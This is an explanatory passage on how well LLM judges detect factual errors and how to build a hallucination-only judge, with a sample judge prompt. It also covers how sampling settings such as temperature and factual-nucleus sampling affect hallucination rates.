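Current judges do much better when finding errors is their only task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), models such as GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified answers by accuracy alone and were right about 96–97% of the time. They were right on only 60–70% of ambiguous items, which accounted for 359 of the 406 errors with the simplest instructions. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) gave two small judges one claim at a time. They accepted only 4–6% of the false claims about well-known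 facts, but they also rejected many claims they should have accepted.

These results suggest that whether a judge misses an obvious falsehood now depends mostly on what it is looking for. A subtle falsehood in a well-written answer is still hard to catch. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested whether Claude models could spot a rewrite that turns hearsay into fact, as when an AI assistant saves a rumour to its memory as established. The researchers asked the judge directly whether the saved version would mislead a later reader. On realistic examples, it missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged, explaining that the rewrite had kept the "core fact". A larger model missed fewer, but still missed some. The researchers tried only one set of instructions, so better wording might help.

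Fluent reasoning can also hide an error. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), judges saw each answer with the reasoning that led to it. When the researchers inserted unrelated true statements into the reasoning, almost all the judges accepted significantly fewer answers. The insertions did not change the answers, so the judges must have been responding partly to how smoothly the reasoning read. Weaker judges were easier to mislead.

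A judge that detects errors may still give scores that don't reflect how many there are. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking correct answers to 100 questions and adding errors in four steps. In an answer about American independence, the date changes from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, then to 1781, and in the last version the colonies gain independence from Spain. Six open models of various sizes scored each version, with the correct answer for reference. The study measured how closely the scores followed the order of the versions, using a correlation that is −1 when every added set of errors lowers the score. The judges' correlations ranged from −0.70 to −0.86, while methods that split answers into claims and checked each one reached −0.94 to −0.96. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones might narrow the difference.

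### Errors that the judge outweighs

The best evidence that judges can notice an error and still prefer the answer comes from an experiment in *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023). The experiment used 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answer to each question, and the researchers checked and edited them. Some versions were correct, some had one minor factual error, some had about three minor ones, and some had about three major ones. Others were factually correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

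The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major errors were harder to overlook. For example, one answer recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

Judges compared every pair of versions in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. The human judges were 377 crowd workers and 20 experts with master's degrees, who judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The model judges were GPT-4 and Claude-1, and their instructions listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, much like those of MT-Bench.

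Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A version's rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The last column of the table comes from a second round, in which GPT-4 judged accuracy alone.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | GPT-4, accuracy only |
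|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 | 1200 |
| One minor error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 | 1120 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 | 993 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 | 1158 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 | 794 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 | 1018 |

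GPT-4's judgments gave the longer answers with several minor errors an Elo rating of 1206 and the short, correct ones 1096. That 110-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 65% for the answers with errors when the two are compared. Claude-1 also rated the answers with errors higher, while the experts rated the two versions almost equally.

GPT-4 detected at least some of the errors. Among answers of about 100 words, its ratings fell steadily as the errors became more numerous or more serious. When it judged accuracy alone, it rated the short, correct answers well ahead, at 1158 to 993. Wu and Aji read its explanations and found cases in which it had detected major errors and still rated the answer above a short, correct one. On average, though, major errors lowered its ratings more than brevity did.

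These judges are several generations old, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The closest recent evidence is *JudgeProfile* by Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), who asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge chose the better answer overall and separately compared the two on 87 attributes, including clarity, specificity and correctness. The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute by finding the weights that best predicted its overall choices.

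The weights differed between judges but were stable for each one. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights describe patterns in the judges' choices but don't explain how the judges make them. Even so, they are good evidence that a recent judge can give accuracy less weight than another quality.

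Cao and colleagues also found that judges who disagreed about the better answer still agreed on 83.6% of the attribute comparisons, which suggests that they often see the same qualities but weigh them differently. They agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, while random choice would give 50%. So when judges disagree about an answer's facts, it is probably partly because some of them missed an error.

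A judge may also have information about an error that its score doesn't reflect. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two models score news summaries for consistency, meaning whether any statement contradicts the source article. They also recorded the models' internal activity just before each score and trained a simple classifier to predict expert ratings from it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts and 0 is chance, Qwen 3.5's own scores reached 0.53 and the classifier reached 0.69. For Gemma 3, the scores did better than the classifier, at 0.64 and 0.56. Only the classifier had learned from expert ratings, so part of Qwen's gap may come from learning how experts use the scale.

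An explanation that doesn't mention a false date is weak evidence that the judge missed it. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) put eight models in the role of a court judge and planted an error in a lawyer's submission. The models adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings but openly corrected it in only 9%. Stating the duty to correct errors raised the correction rate to 25%. Writing a ruling is different from scoring a response, but the result suggests that a judge can avoid an error without mentioning it.

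### Criteria that influence one another

Asking the judge to mark each factor separately, and reading just the accuracy mark, works only if that mark is independent of the others. In Wu and Aji's second round, it was not entirely independent: GPT-4 rated correct but ungrammatical answers at 1018 for accuracy, below the 1120 it gave to fluent answers with one factual error.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from a site where users compare chatbots. Four judges compared each answer with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Their instructions were to keep the criteria separate, consider how much each should count, and then give an overall verdict.

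The judges' scores for most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, so a model that ranked high on one criterion almost always ranked high on the others. Some of this correlation is real, since a stronger model is likely to be both more correct and better written. But a more complete answer is often less concise, and judges that distinguished between the two would be unlikely to produce correlations this high.

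Feuer and colleagues then tested whether the five marks accounted for the overall verdict. They fitted an equation of this form, along with a more flexible one that let the criteria interact:

overall verdict = constant + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + remainder

The remainder is the part of the verdict that the five marks can't explain. It made up 26% of the variation for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it gave its verdict without reasoning first. In that last case, the five marks together barely help predict which answer the judge preferred.

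All four judges were small or old, and the questions were not chosen to test factual knowledge, so the figures may not hold for a current judge. Cao and colleagues predicted their judges' choices about 82% of the time using 87 attributes instead of five. That fits the idea that overall verdicts depend on many qualities that a short list of criteria leaves out.

Newer studies show the same kind of influence more directly. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can shift when the other criteria change, even though the answer stays the same. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) varied the writing style of research proposals and found that it affected clarity scores most, then feasibility scores. Style may legitimately affect a proposal's clarity, but not whether the project is feasible.

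Human experts can judge content and style separately. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took a Polish exam for members of a legal appeals board. The models cited statutes that don't exist and applied real ones to the wrong points. The examining committee criticised the legal reasoning but found the style and language exceptionally good.

### False detail that raises the score

A model that can't reliably give the date the Suez Canal opened could write "in the 1860s", which is true, or "on 4 March 1867", which is more specific but false. A judge that can't check the date may score the false answer higher than the true one because it is more detailed.

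The evidence that a general-quality judge can hide factual errors is mostly indirect. Judges have long preferred longer answers, even when the extra length adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and had GPT-4 put a reworded copy of each list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and one of them praised it as more detailed. GPT-4 preferred it in only two. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on training, still warns that less capable judges may mark very long wrong answers as correct, which can mislead a model trained on their verdicts.

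Wu and Aji's results are evidence against the idea that judges prefer false detail itself, rather than just longer answers. The minor errors in their study were often invented specifics, such as a meditation teacher named John Zen, and GPT-4 rated answers with these errors lower than correct answers of similar length. The only hint of a preference for false detail comes from the crowd workers, who rated short answers with one minor error at 1002 and short, correct answers at 970, a difference that could be due to chance.

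More recent results suggest that the effect of detail depends on whose preferences the judge follows. Cao and colleagues compared sets of answers that people, models or benchmarks had already labelled, and found that the preferred answers tended to be wordier in one set and less wordy in another. In one comparison of two home-workout plans, all 19 judges in the analysis agreed on which was more specific, but only some preferred it.

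A direct test of whether a general-quality judge rewards false detail would need three versions of each answer: one vague and true, one specific and true, and one specific and false. The judge rewards false detail if it scores the specific false version above the vague true one. This matters for decoding because a method that makes a model more cautious may replace a specific false date with a vague true one. The judge could then score the answer lower even though the change removed an error.

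### Agreement with human preferences

The main argument for general-quality judges is that they can agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench, and that users care about more than accuracy. An answer can be free of errors and still miss the point of the question. A test of decoding therefore needs a judge that predicts which answer people will prefer, to detect answers that have become evasive or hard to read.

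GPT-4 will probably agree with people less than 85% of the time when it compares decoding methods. With ties included, it agreed with people on 66% of first-turn answers, and people agreed with one another on 63%. Agreement was close to 100% when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% when the two were similar. The 70% figure is more relevant to decoding because two methods applied to the same model will usually produce similar answers.

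A judge's high agreement with people is also a poor measure of how well it detects factual errors if those people don't check facts. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of answers, 15 contain a detailed answer with a false claim and a plain, correct answer. People who don't check facts prefer the detailed answer in 12 of those 15 pairs.

| | Agreement on the 15 pairs with an error | Agreement on the other 85 pairs | Total |
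|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that always prefers the detailed answer | 12 | 73 | 85% |
| Judge that catches every error | 3 | 73 | 76% |

Anyone who chose between these two judges by agreement with human preferences would pick the one that ignores facts, because the one that catches every error agrees with people less often.

People can miss errors even when asked only about accuracy. In Wu and Aji's study, crowd workers gave short answers with several major errors a rating of 955, almost the same as the 963 for short, correct ones. Experts clearly separated the two, so the choice of voters matters. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbot answers became more plausible and fluent, which suggests that preference votes will become less informative about accuracy as models write better.

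The graduate students who cast most of the MT-Bench votes may have been more careful than crowd workers, but they could also be persuaded. When voters who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its explanation, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Sometimes the explanation presumably pointed out something they had missed. But a voter who read GPT-4's explanation of the Federal Reserve answer would have seen a clear, confident argument that a false statement was accurate.

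## Building a judge that scores factual errors alone

A tester can ask a judge only about factual errors and get the quality score from a separate request, so that style and detail don't outweigh a false date. The judge needs a definition of an error, something to check the answer against, and a fixed format for its verdict. The tester then has to measure how often the judge is wrong, because even a careful judge misses some errors and flags some true statements.

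### Separate requests for hallucination and quality

One request for both scores is cheaper, but each score may influence the other, as the near-identical rankings in Feuer and colleagues' study suggest.

The most direct comparison so far gives only weak support for scoring each criterion in a separate request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had three language models judge nine sets of human-labelled work, including essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, once with one criterion per request and once with the whole list. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed no accuracy difference larger than five points and seven were inconclusive. In the other four, giving the whole list raised accuracy by about six points for two judges on learners' essays, but lowered it by 5.3 points for one judge on answers to long questions and by 4.5 points for another on assistant replies. Only the gains on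 essays were still clearly significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Many of those criteria, such as vocabulary in the essays, had nothing to do with factual errors, so the result may not carry over to hallucination. Separate requests still seem the safer choice because using them in that study cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, even with 4.9 times as many requests. They also let the tester give the hallucination judge evidence that the quality judge doesn't need.

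A judge that scores accuracy in a separate request still sees the writing. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 marked down ungrammatical answers even when it judged accuracy alone. A stricter method is to have one model extract the claims and another check them without seeing the answer, so the checker can't reward good prose or detail.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives separate instructions for judging factuality, coherence and helpfulness. The helpfulness instructions are useful for the quality score because they cover relevance, depth, practical use and clarity but not accuracy, so a false date should count against an answer only once. A tester who wants scores comparable with published MT-Bench results needs the original MT-Bench instructions, which do include accuracy.

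### Writing the hallucination instructions

The instructions should tell the judge what counts as an error, what to ignore, and what to do with guesses, opinions and fiction. For a judge that sees the whole answer and some evidence, they could read:

> Check the answer below for false or unsupported statements, using the evidence provided.
>
> List each checkable statement that the writer presents as fact. Mark it *supported* if the evidence confirms it, *false* if the evidence contradicts it, and *not found* if the evidence does neither. Quote the words that decide the label.
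>
> If the writer hedges a statement ("probably", "I think"), keep the hedge, check the statement anyway and add the label *hedged*.
>
> Skip opinions, advice and anything the user asked the writer to invent, but check any real-world facts they rely on.
>
> If the writer declines to answer or admits not knowing, write *abstained*. This is not an error.
>
> Ignore style, length, tone, helpfulness and anything the writer left out.

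The tester can use the labels to report two hallucination rates, one that counts only statements labeled false and one that also counts statements the evidence doesn't cover. Some of the uncovered statements will be true but obscure, so if the judge makes no mistakes, the share of statements that are actually false lies between the two rates.

The judge should count hedged errors separately from other errors. If it ignored them, a method could get a perfect score by putting "probably" in front of every statement. Counting them the same as other errors would give a model no credit for expressing uncertainty.

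Under the rule about invention, a short story that moves the opening of the Suez Canal to 1867 contains no hallucination, but a travel post that puts a real volcano on the wrong Hawaiian island does contain one. In a conversation, the judge also needs the earlier turns, to show what words like "it" refer to, and an instruction to check only the latest answer.

Published instructions differ on these points. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, used a hallucination prompt from Coze Loop, a set of open-source evaluation tools from ByteDance. The prompt instructs the judge to ignore style, grammar and presentation, and to score a short factual response above a longer one with unsupported claims. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*,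 wrote a more lenient prompt for answers that a model had to base on a source text.

| Instructions | What the judge checks against | Doubtful statements | Admitting a lack of information | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coze Loop | A supplied text and sometimes a reference answer | Errors, if the text doesn't support them | Encouraged | Pass or fail |
| Wang and colleagues (factuality) | Its own memory | No rule | No rule | 1 to 5, or the better of two answers |
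| Lee and colleagues | The user's prompt and source text | Not errors | Scores 0, the best score | 0 to 100 |

The Coze Loop prompt is the closest of these to a judge that scores errors alone, but a tester would have to adapt it. Its judge accepts only facts that the supplied text supports, so it measures faithfulness and would reject a true statement that the text leaves out. The judge must also consider the number and severity of hallucinations but can only pass or fail the answer, so it could reasonably do either when an answer has one small error.

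Coze Loop's separate correctness prompt is less suitable, despite its name. It tells the judge to deduct points for missing information as well as for factual errors, so a brief, accurate answer can fail.

How a judge scores abstention can change whether a method appears to reduce hallucination. Lee and colleagues give the best possible score to a response that correctly states that the source lacks the information. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detection methods, instead counts every refusal as a hallucination. A decoding method that turned wrong answers into refusals would look much better under the first rule and no better under the second.

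### Choosing the evidence

A judge can rely on its memory, a reference answer, a supplied text or a web search. Each choice makes some errors impossible to catch.

| Evidence | What the judge can catch | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Its own memory | False statements about well-known facts | Obscure or recent facts, and mistakes it shares with the tested model |
| A reference answer | Statements that contradict the reference | Statements about anything the reference leaves out |
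| A supplied text | Statements that the text contradicts or doesn't support | Whether the text is right, and whether an added statement is true |
| Web search | False statements about obscure or recent facts | Facts that the search doesn't find, and errors that many websites repeat |

A judge of long answers to obscure questions usually works best when it searches the web and reads whole documents, as HalluHard's judge does. For short questions with one correct answer, the judge rarely needs more than a reference answer.

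Retrieving evidence doesn't guarantee a good verdict. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. One method retrieved five passages for each claim and had a small model estimate whether any of them supported it. Another used a separate language model as judge. Both gave almost the same scores to right and wrong answers, and rated the right ones slightly more suspicious. Cherif ran all the language models on a single modest graphics card, so the judge was presumably small too, and a stronger one might do much better. The best method had each model rate its own answers. It gave a wrong answer a more suspicious score than a right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

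The tester should save whatever evidence the judge uses and reuse it, so that if both decoding methods produce the same claim, the judge sees the same passages each time. Otherwise a change in the search results could look like a difference between the methods.

### Choosing the form of the verdict

For answers longer than a sentence or two, a verdict on each claim is the most useful because it gives both the hallucination rate and the number of supported claims. A yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer is simpler and works well for short factual questions, but it gives a long answer with one error the same verdict as one with ten.

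Scores on a scale are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues repeatedly edited prompts to provoke hallucinations and kept the answer that their judge scored highest for hallucination in each of 1,000 runs. The judge gave 756 of those answers at least 80 out of 100, but a separate, model-assisted check of each claim found an unsupported statement in only 577. At least 179 answers therefore scored 80 or more even though the check found no unsupported statement in them. The judge may have been right about some of these, because half the runs were meant to provoke errors of reasoning or interpretation, which the check could miss. But a score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of the statements are false, since only 35% of the claims in those answers (1,352 of 3,821) were unsupported.

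An expert rescored 50 of the answers and came within ten points of the judge on 45 of them. This suggests people can use the scale in much the same way as the judge. But most of those answers had very high scores, so the comparison is a weak test of whether the judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

A coarse scale also hides small differences. Wang and colleagues compared judges' scores out of five with the same judges' choices between pairs of answers. GPT-4o's scores and choices conflicted in 28% of cases, counting those where it scored two answers equally but preferred one. When three open models judged factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, their scores and choices conflicted in 46% to 52% of cases on average.

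Part of the remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. In one of the paper's examples, a judge assigns a probability of 62% to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4. The most probable score is 3, but the weighted average is about 3.4, which separates this answer from one that gets a 3 with a probability near 100%. This averaging, combined with a 100-point scale, reduced GPT-4o's conflicts to 23%, but it requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

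Asking a judge to choose between two answers can reveal differences too small to show up on a rating scale, but it doesn't produce a hallucination rate. The question can also be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues ask the judge which answer is more factually accurate, but they don't specify whether to compare the number of false claims or the share of claims that are false. If one answer has one false claim out of ten and the other has one out of two, the number is the same, but the share is 10% in the first and 50% in the second.

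### Testing the judge with planted errors

A tester can measure how often the judge is wrong by taking answers that people have checked, changing one fact in each, and having the judge check both versions. The judge's miss rate is the share of planted errors it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of true claims it flags.

The simplest way to plant an error is to apply a rule, such as moving a date back two years. A program can then confirm that each altered answer differs from the original. Having a model write the false version gives more varied and natural errors, but a program can't easily tell whether the model followed the instruction.

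A mistake in generating the false answers can make a judge look worse than it is. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had a model write false answers in Turkish and asked three judges to choose between them and correct ones. One judge, GLM, chose correctly only 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English test, because a five-token limit meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts had also cut off the false answers. The gap appeared with both 50 and 500 questions, and an experiment with a different model writing the answers seemed to explain it. When Ballı read the false answers, he found that most consisted of a few words such as "Of course", and some were copies of the correct answer. After he fixed the limit, GLM chose correctly every time.

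Ballı then changed the first number in each of 50 sentences by rule and deliberately let the program skip some. A simple comparison of the texts found all 20 unchanged sentences. For errors written by a model, he recommends reading 15 to 20 examples from each condition before calculating anything. If a share p of the examples is faulty, the number needed to see at least one with confidence C is:

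n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Reading 13 examples gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty example if 30% are faulty, but it takes 44 if only 10% are. Reading 20 will therefore expose a broken program but may miss an occasional faulty item.

For each answer in their training set, Zangooei and colleagues had one model write a version that should get the opposite verdict, and a second model compare the two in both orders. They kept a pair only if the second model reached the intended verdict both times. This can filter out many bad examples, but it also tends to remove errors that are hard for models to detect, which are the most useful for testing a judge.

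Errors planted by rule, such as a randomly changed year, probably make a judge look better than it is, because they are easier to spot than a model's own errors. A model's own errors are usually claims to which it gave a high probability, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the judge will often find them likely too. The test should therefore include mistakes that the tested model has made, each corrected by a person to give the true version.

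### What the judge's mistakes do to the results

In this invented example, a judge misses 30% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 20% of a model's claims are false, the judge catches 70% of them, which is 14% of all claims. It also flags 5% of the remaining 80%, or another 4%. It therefore reports a hallucination rate of 18%, which looks close to the truth only because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. In general:

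reported rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Now suppose a new decoding method lowers the true rate to 15%.

| | True rate | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 14% | 4% | 18% |
| New method | 15% | 10.5% | 4.25% | 14.75% |
| Difference | 5 points | | | 3.25 points |

The judge reports only 65% of the real improvement, because 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.65. Detecting the smaller difference with the same confidence takes more than twice as many claims. If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula also works in reverse:

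true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

For the baseline, this gives (18% − 5%) / 0.65 = 20%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's error rates. If the judge misses 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95% margin of error on its miss rate is about nine points.

False alarms matter more when a model makes few errors. With a true error rate of 2%, the same judge would report 6.3%, and more than three quarters of the claims it flagged would be correct. A judge that is good enough for obscure legal questions could be useless on questions that current models nearly always get right.

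The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both methods. Suppose the new method leaves the true rate at 20% but makes errors sound more natural, so that the judge misses 40% of them instead of 30%. The judge would then report 16% for the new method and 18% for the baseline, a false improvement of two points. To detect this, the tester should plant errors in answers from both methods and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each.

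### Comparing the judge with people

People should also fact-check a random sample of real claims by looking them up, without knowing which method produced them or what the judge decided. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes that in HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings of assistant replies, correctness ratings have a 0.94 correlation with overall helpfulness ratings. A judge could therefore match the correctness ratings closely without being good at finding errors. Agreement with a second language model can't replace the human checks, because models tend to share mistakes.

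One successful comparison with human labels is not enough to validate a metric, because the metric may do poorly on other data. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several hallucination metrics with human labels on dialogue replies and answers to questions. GPT-4 as judge was the most consistent, with an average F1 score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give 0.50 to 0.56. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.74 to 0.83 on three sets of dialogue replies, but only 0.49 and 0.53 on the two sets from another benchmark, HaluEval.

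Two other metrics looked good on some of the data because they marked every reply as a hallucination, and most of the replies in those sets were hallucinations. Reporting misses and false alarms separately would expose this, because the false-alarm rate would be 100%.

Newer judges do better. On questions from HaluEval, Zangooei and colleagues measured F1 scores of 87.5% for GPT-5.6 and 91.0% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, with the Coze Loop prompt and a supplied text. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 88.7% as released and 99.6% after training on pairs of answers with opposite verdicts. However, its training and test questions both came from HaluEval, where *The Illusion of Progress* found that false answers tend to be longer than true ones. A judge trained on HaluEval could therefore learn to use length as a clue, which would mislead it in a test of a decoding method that shortens answers.

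Older metrics that count shared words are particularly sensitive to length. One such metric, ROUGE, measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference, and researchers have often treated a low score as a sign of hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual cutoff whether or not they were correct, so a correct answer that adds an explanation can count as a hallucination.

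The study also had people label 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and a GPT-4o-mini judge disagreed. In its results table, both caught 95.7% of the hallucinations. But only 40.1% of the answers that ROUGE flagged were hallucinations, compared with 73.6% for the judge, so about a quarter of the judge's flags were false alarms. Because the researchers selected difficult cases, these percentages don't describe ordinary answers, but they are good evidence that the judge was better than ROUGE.

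The choice of metric affected conclusions about other methods. One detector flags text to which the model assigns low probability. With labels from ROUGE, it ranked a hallucinated answer from Mistral as more suspicious than a correct one 85% of the time. With labels from the GPT-4o-mini judge, this fell to 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Short and empty answers

A judge that looks only for errors favours answers that say little, which is the opposite of a general-quality judge's weakness. It passes a blank reply, and it scores "The canal opened in the nineteenth century" as highly as a detailed and accurate history. Using the Coze Loop prompt alone to choose a decoding method would therefore reward brevity.

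Kulkarni and colleagues saw this with Google's early Gemma models, which often declined to answer. GPT-4 and the dialogue classifier both scored the models well for declining, but a metric that compared their answers with the reference information scored them poorly.

Testers should therefore always pair the hallucination score with a quality score. They can check the two judges together by giving them some blank replies and some that say only "I don't know". The hallucination judge should find no errors in these, and the quality judge should score them well below a correct, informative answer. If the quality judge doesn't, testers won't be able to tell from the scores when a decoding method reduces hallucination by making the model say less.

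## Sampling settings and choosing among several drafts

The easiest way to try to reduce hallucination is to change the sampling settings, which takes a line of code and no extra computation. Suppose a model has written "Ferdinand de Lesseps was born in" and the next token can be any of three town names. The probabilities at temperature 1 are made up for this example.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
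|---|---|---|
| Versailles (true) | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Marseille | 0.10 | 0.02 |

As in the Suez example, a lower temperature makes wrong answers rarer. Here they fall from 40% at temperature 1 to 22% at 0.5. The errors add up in longer answers. An answer with five facts like this one is entirely correct only 8% of the time at temperature 1 and 29% of the time at 0.5.

Whether less randomness helps depends, as with the Suez dates, on how often the model's favourite is true. Call that share q, and suppose a true token has a probability of 0.60 when it is the favourite and 0.30 when it isn't:

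accuracy with greedy decoding = q

accuracy at temperature 1 = 0.60q + 0.30(1 − q)

Greedy decoding and sampling are equally accurate when q is about 43%. If the favourite is true for 70% of facts, greedy decoding gets 70% right and sampling 51%. If it is true for only 30%, greedy decoding gets 30% right and sampling 39%. Greedy decoding should therefore help most on familiar questions and could lower accuracy on obscure ones. The choice also matters less as a model becomes more certain, since sampling almost always picks a token with a probability of 0.98.

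### Reducing randomness only where it does harm

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, argue that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at the start. Almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, but few continuations of "Samuel Witwer's father is a" are true, and their model made up "Lutheran minister". Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, lowers top-p with every token:

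pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p is the starting value of top-p, λ sets how fast top-p falls, and ω is its minimum. After each full stop, top-p returns to its starting value. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, top-p is 0.9 for the first token, 0.48 for the seventh and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards.

If every word in the de Lesseps sentence is one token, the town is the seventh token, and top-p has fallen to 0.48 by then. At 0.48 only Versailles is kept, while an ordinary top-p of 0.9 would also keep Paris. If the sentence began "In Versailles", the town would be the second token, when top-p is still 0.81, and Paris could still be chosen. The method therefore works best when the facts come late in the sentence.

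Lee and colleagues tested it on base models that continued a piece of text. They counted a name as an error if it did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, so true names that the article leaves out also counted as errors. These are the results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Decoding | Names not in the article | Repetition at the end of the text | Variety across ten continuations |
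|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 1.2% | 0.78 |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |

With ω at 0.3, factual-nucleus sampling achieved about four fifths of greedy decoding's reduction in errors, with about a fifth of its repetition. It also made fewer errors than ordinary top-p sampling with a lower p at the same level of repetition. The variety scores make greedy decoding look worse for a reader than it is, because it produces the same text all ten times, and ten identical texts can't score much above 0.1. Someone who reads only one answer would notice the repetition within it, but not the lack of variety between answers.

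The results were less clear for a chat model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, tested Llama 2-Chat 7B on 1,000 questions from five domains, using GPT-4 to extract the claims and judge them from memory. They also tried a rule of their own, greedy-nucleus sampling, which takes the most probable token when the model is confident and uses top-p otherwise. They measure confidence by entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability:

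entropy = −Σ p × ln p

The entropy for the three towns is 0.90. It would be 0.15 if the probabilities were 0.97 for Versailles, 0.02 for Paris and 0.01 for Marseille. The table shows the percentage of claims that were false in an average answer, and the last column gives the mean across the five domains.

| Decoding | Biomedicine | Finance | Science | Education | Open domain | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
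| Greedy | 26.7 | 24.6 | 14.1 | 27.7 | 33.2 | 25.2 |
| Top-p | 34.5 | 21.3 | 13.1 | 25.5 | 30.7 | 25.0 |
| Beam search | 32.5 | 21.1 | 14.6 | 25.2 | 29.2 | 24.5 |
| Greedy-nucleus | 25.8 | 25.5 | 14.3 | 28.8 | 36.2 | 26.1 |
| Factual-nucleus | 29.1 | 24.5 | 11.3 | 26.6 | 32.2 | 24.7 |

Beam search does best in three of the five domains, and greedy-nucleus and factual-nucleus sampling do best in one each, but the means are all within two points of one another. Li and colleagues conclude that sampling causes more hallucinations in professional fields such as biomedicine, and that greedy decoding causes more in open-ended ones such as education. That may be true, but with about 200 questions per domain, some of the pattern could be chance. The top-p figure for science is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 15.1%. For ChatGPT, the means were 13.8% with greedy decoding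 and 13.9% with top-p.

They also conclude that balancing randomness and accuracy helps to preserve text quality, but they report only hallucination rates for the two new rules. Both rules were also sensitive to their settings. A more basic weakness of greedy-nucleus sampling is that it removes randomness where the model is already almost certain and sampling would rarely go wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, for example, it would still choose among the three towns at random.

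### What changing the temperature does

The broadest evidence for greedy decoding comes from Kulkarni and colleagues, who compared five decoding methods across 37 open models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on TruthfulQA and on FaithDial, a set of conversations in which each reply must stick to a supplied text. Greedy decoding and beam search produced fewer hallucinations than the three kinds of sampling. The decoding method had a statistically significant effect on eight of nine metrics for TruthfulQA and on all nine for FaithDial. However, with this many models, even a slight difference can easily be statistically significant.

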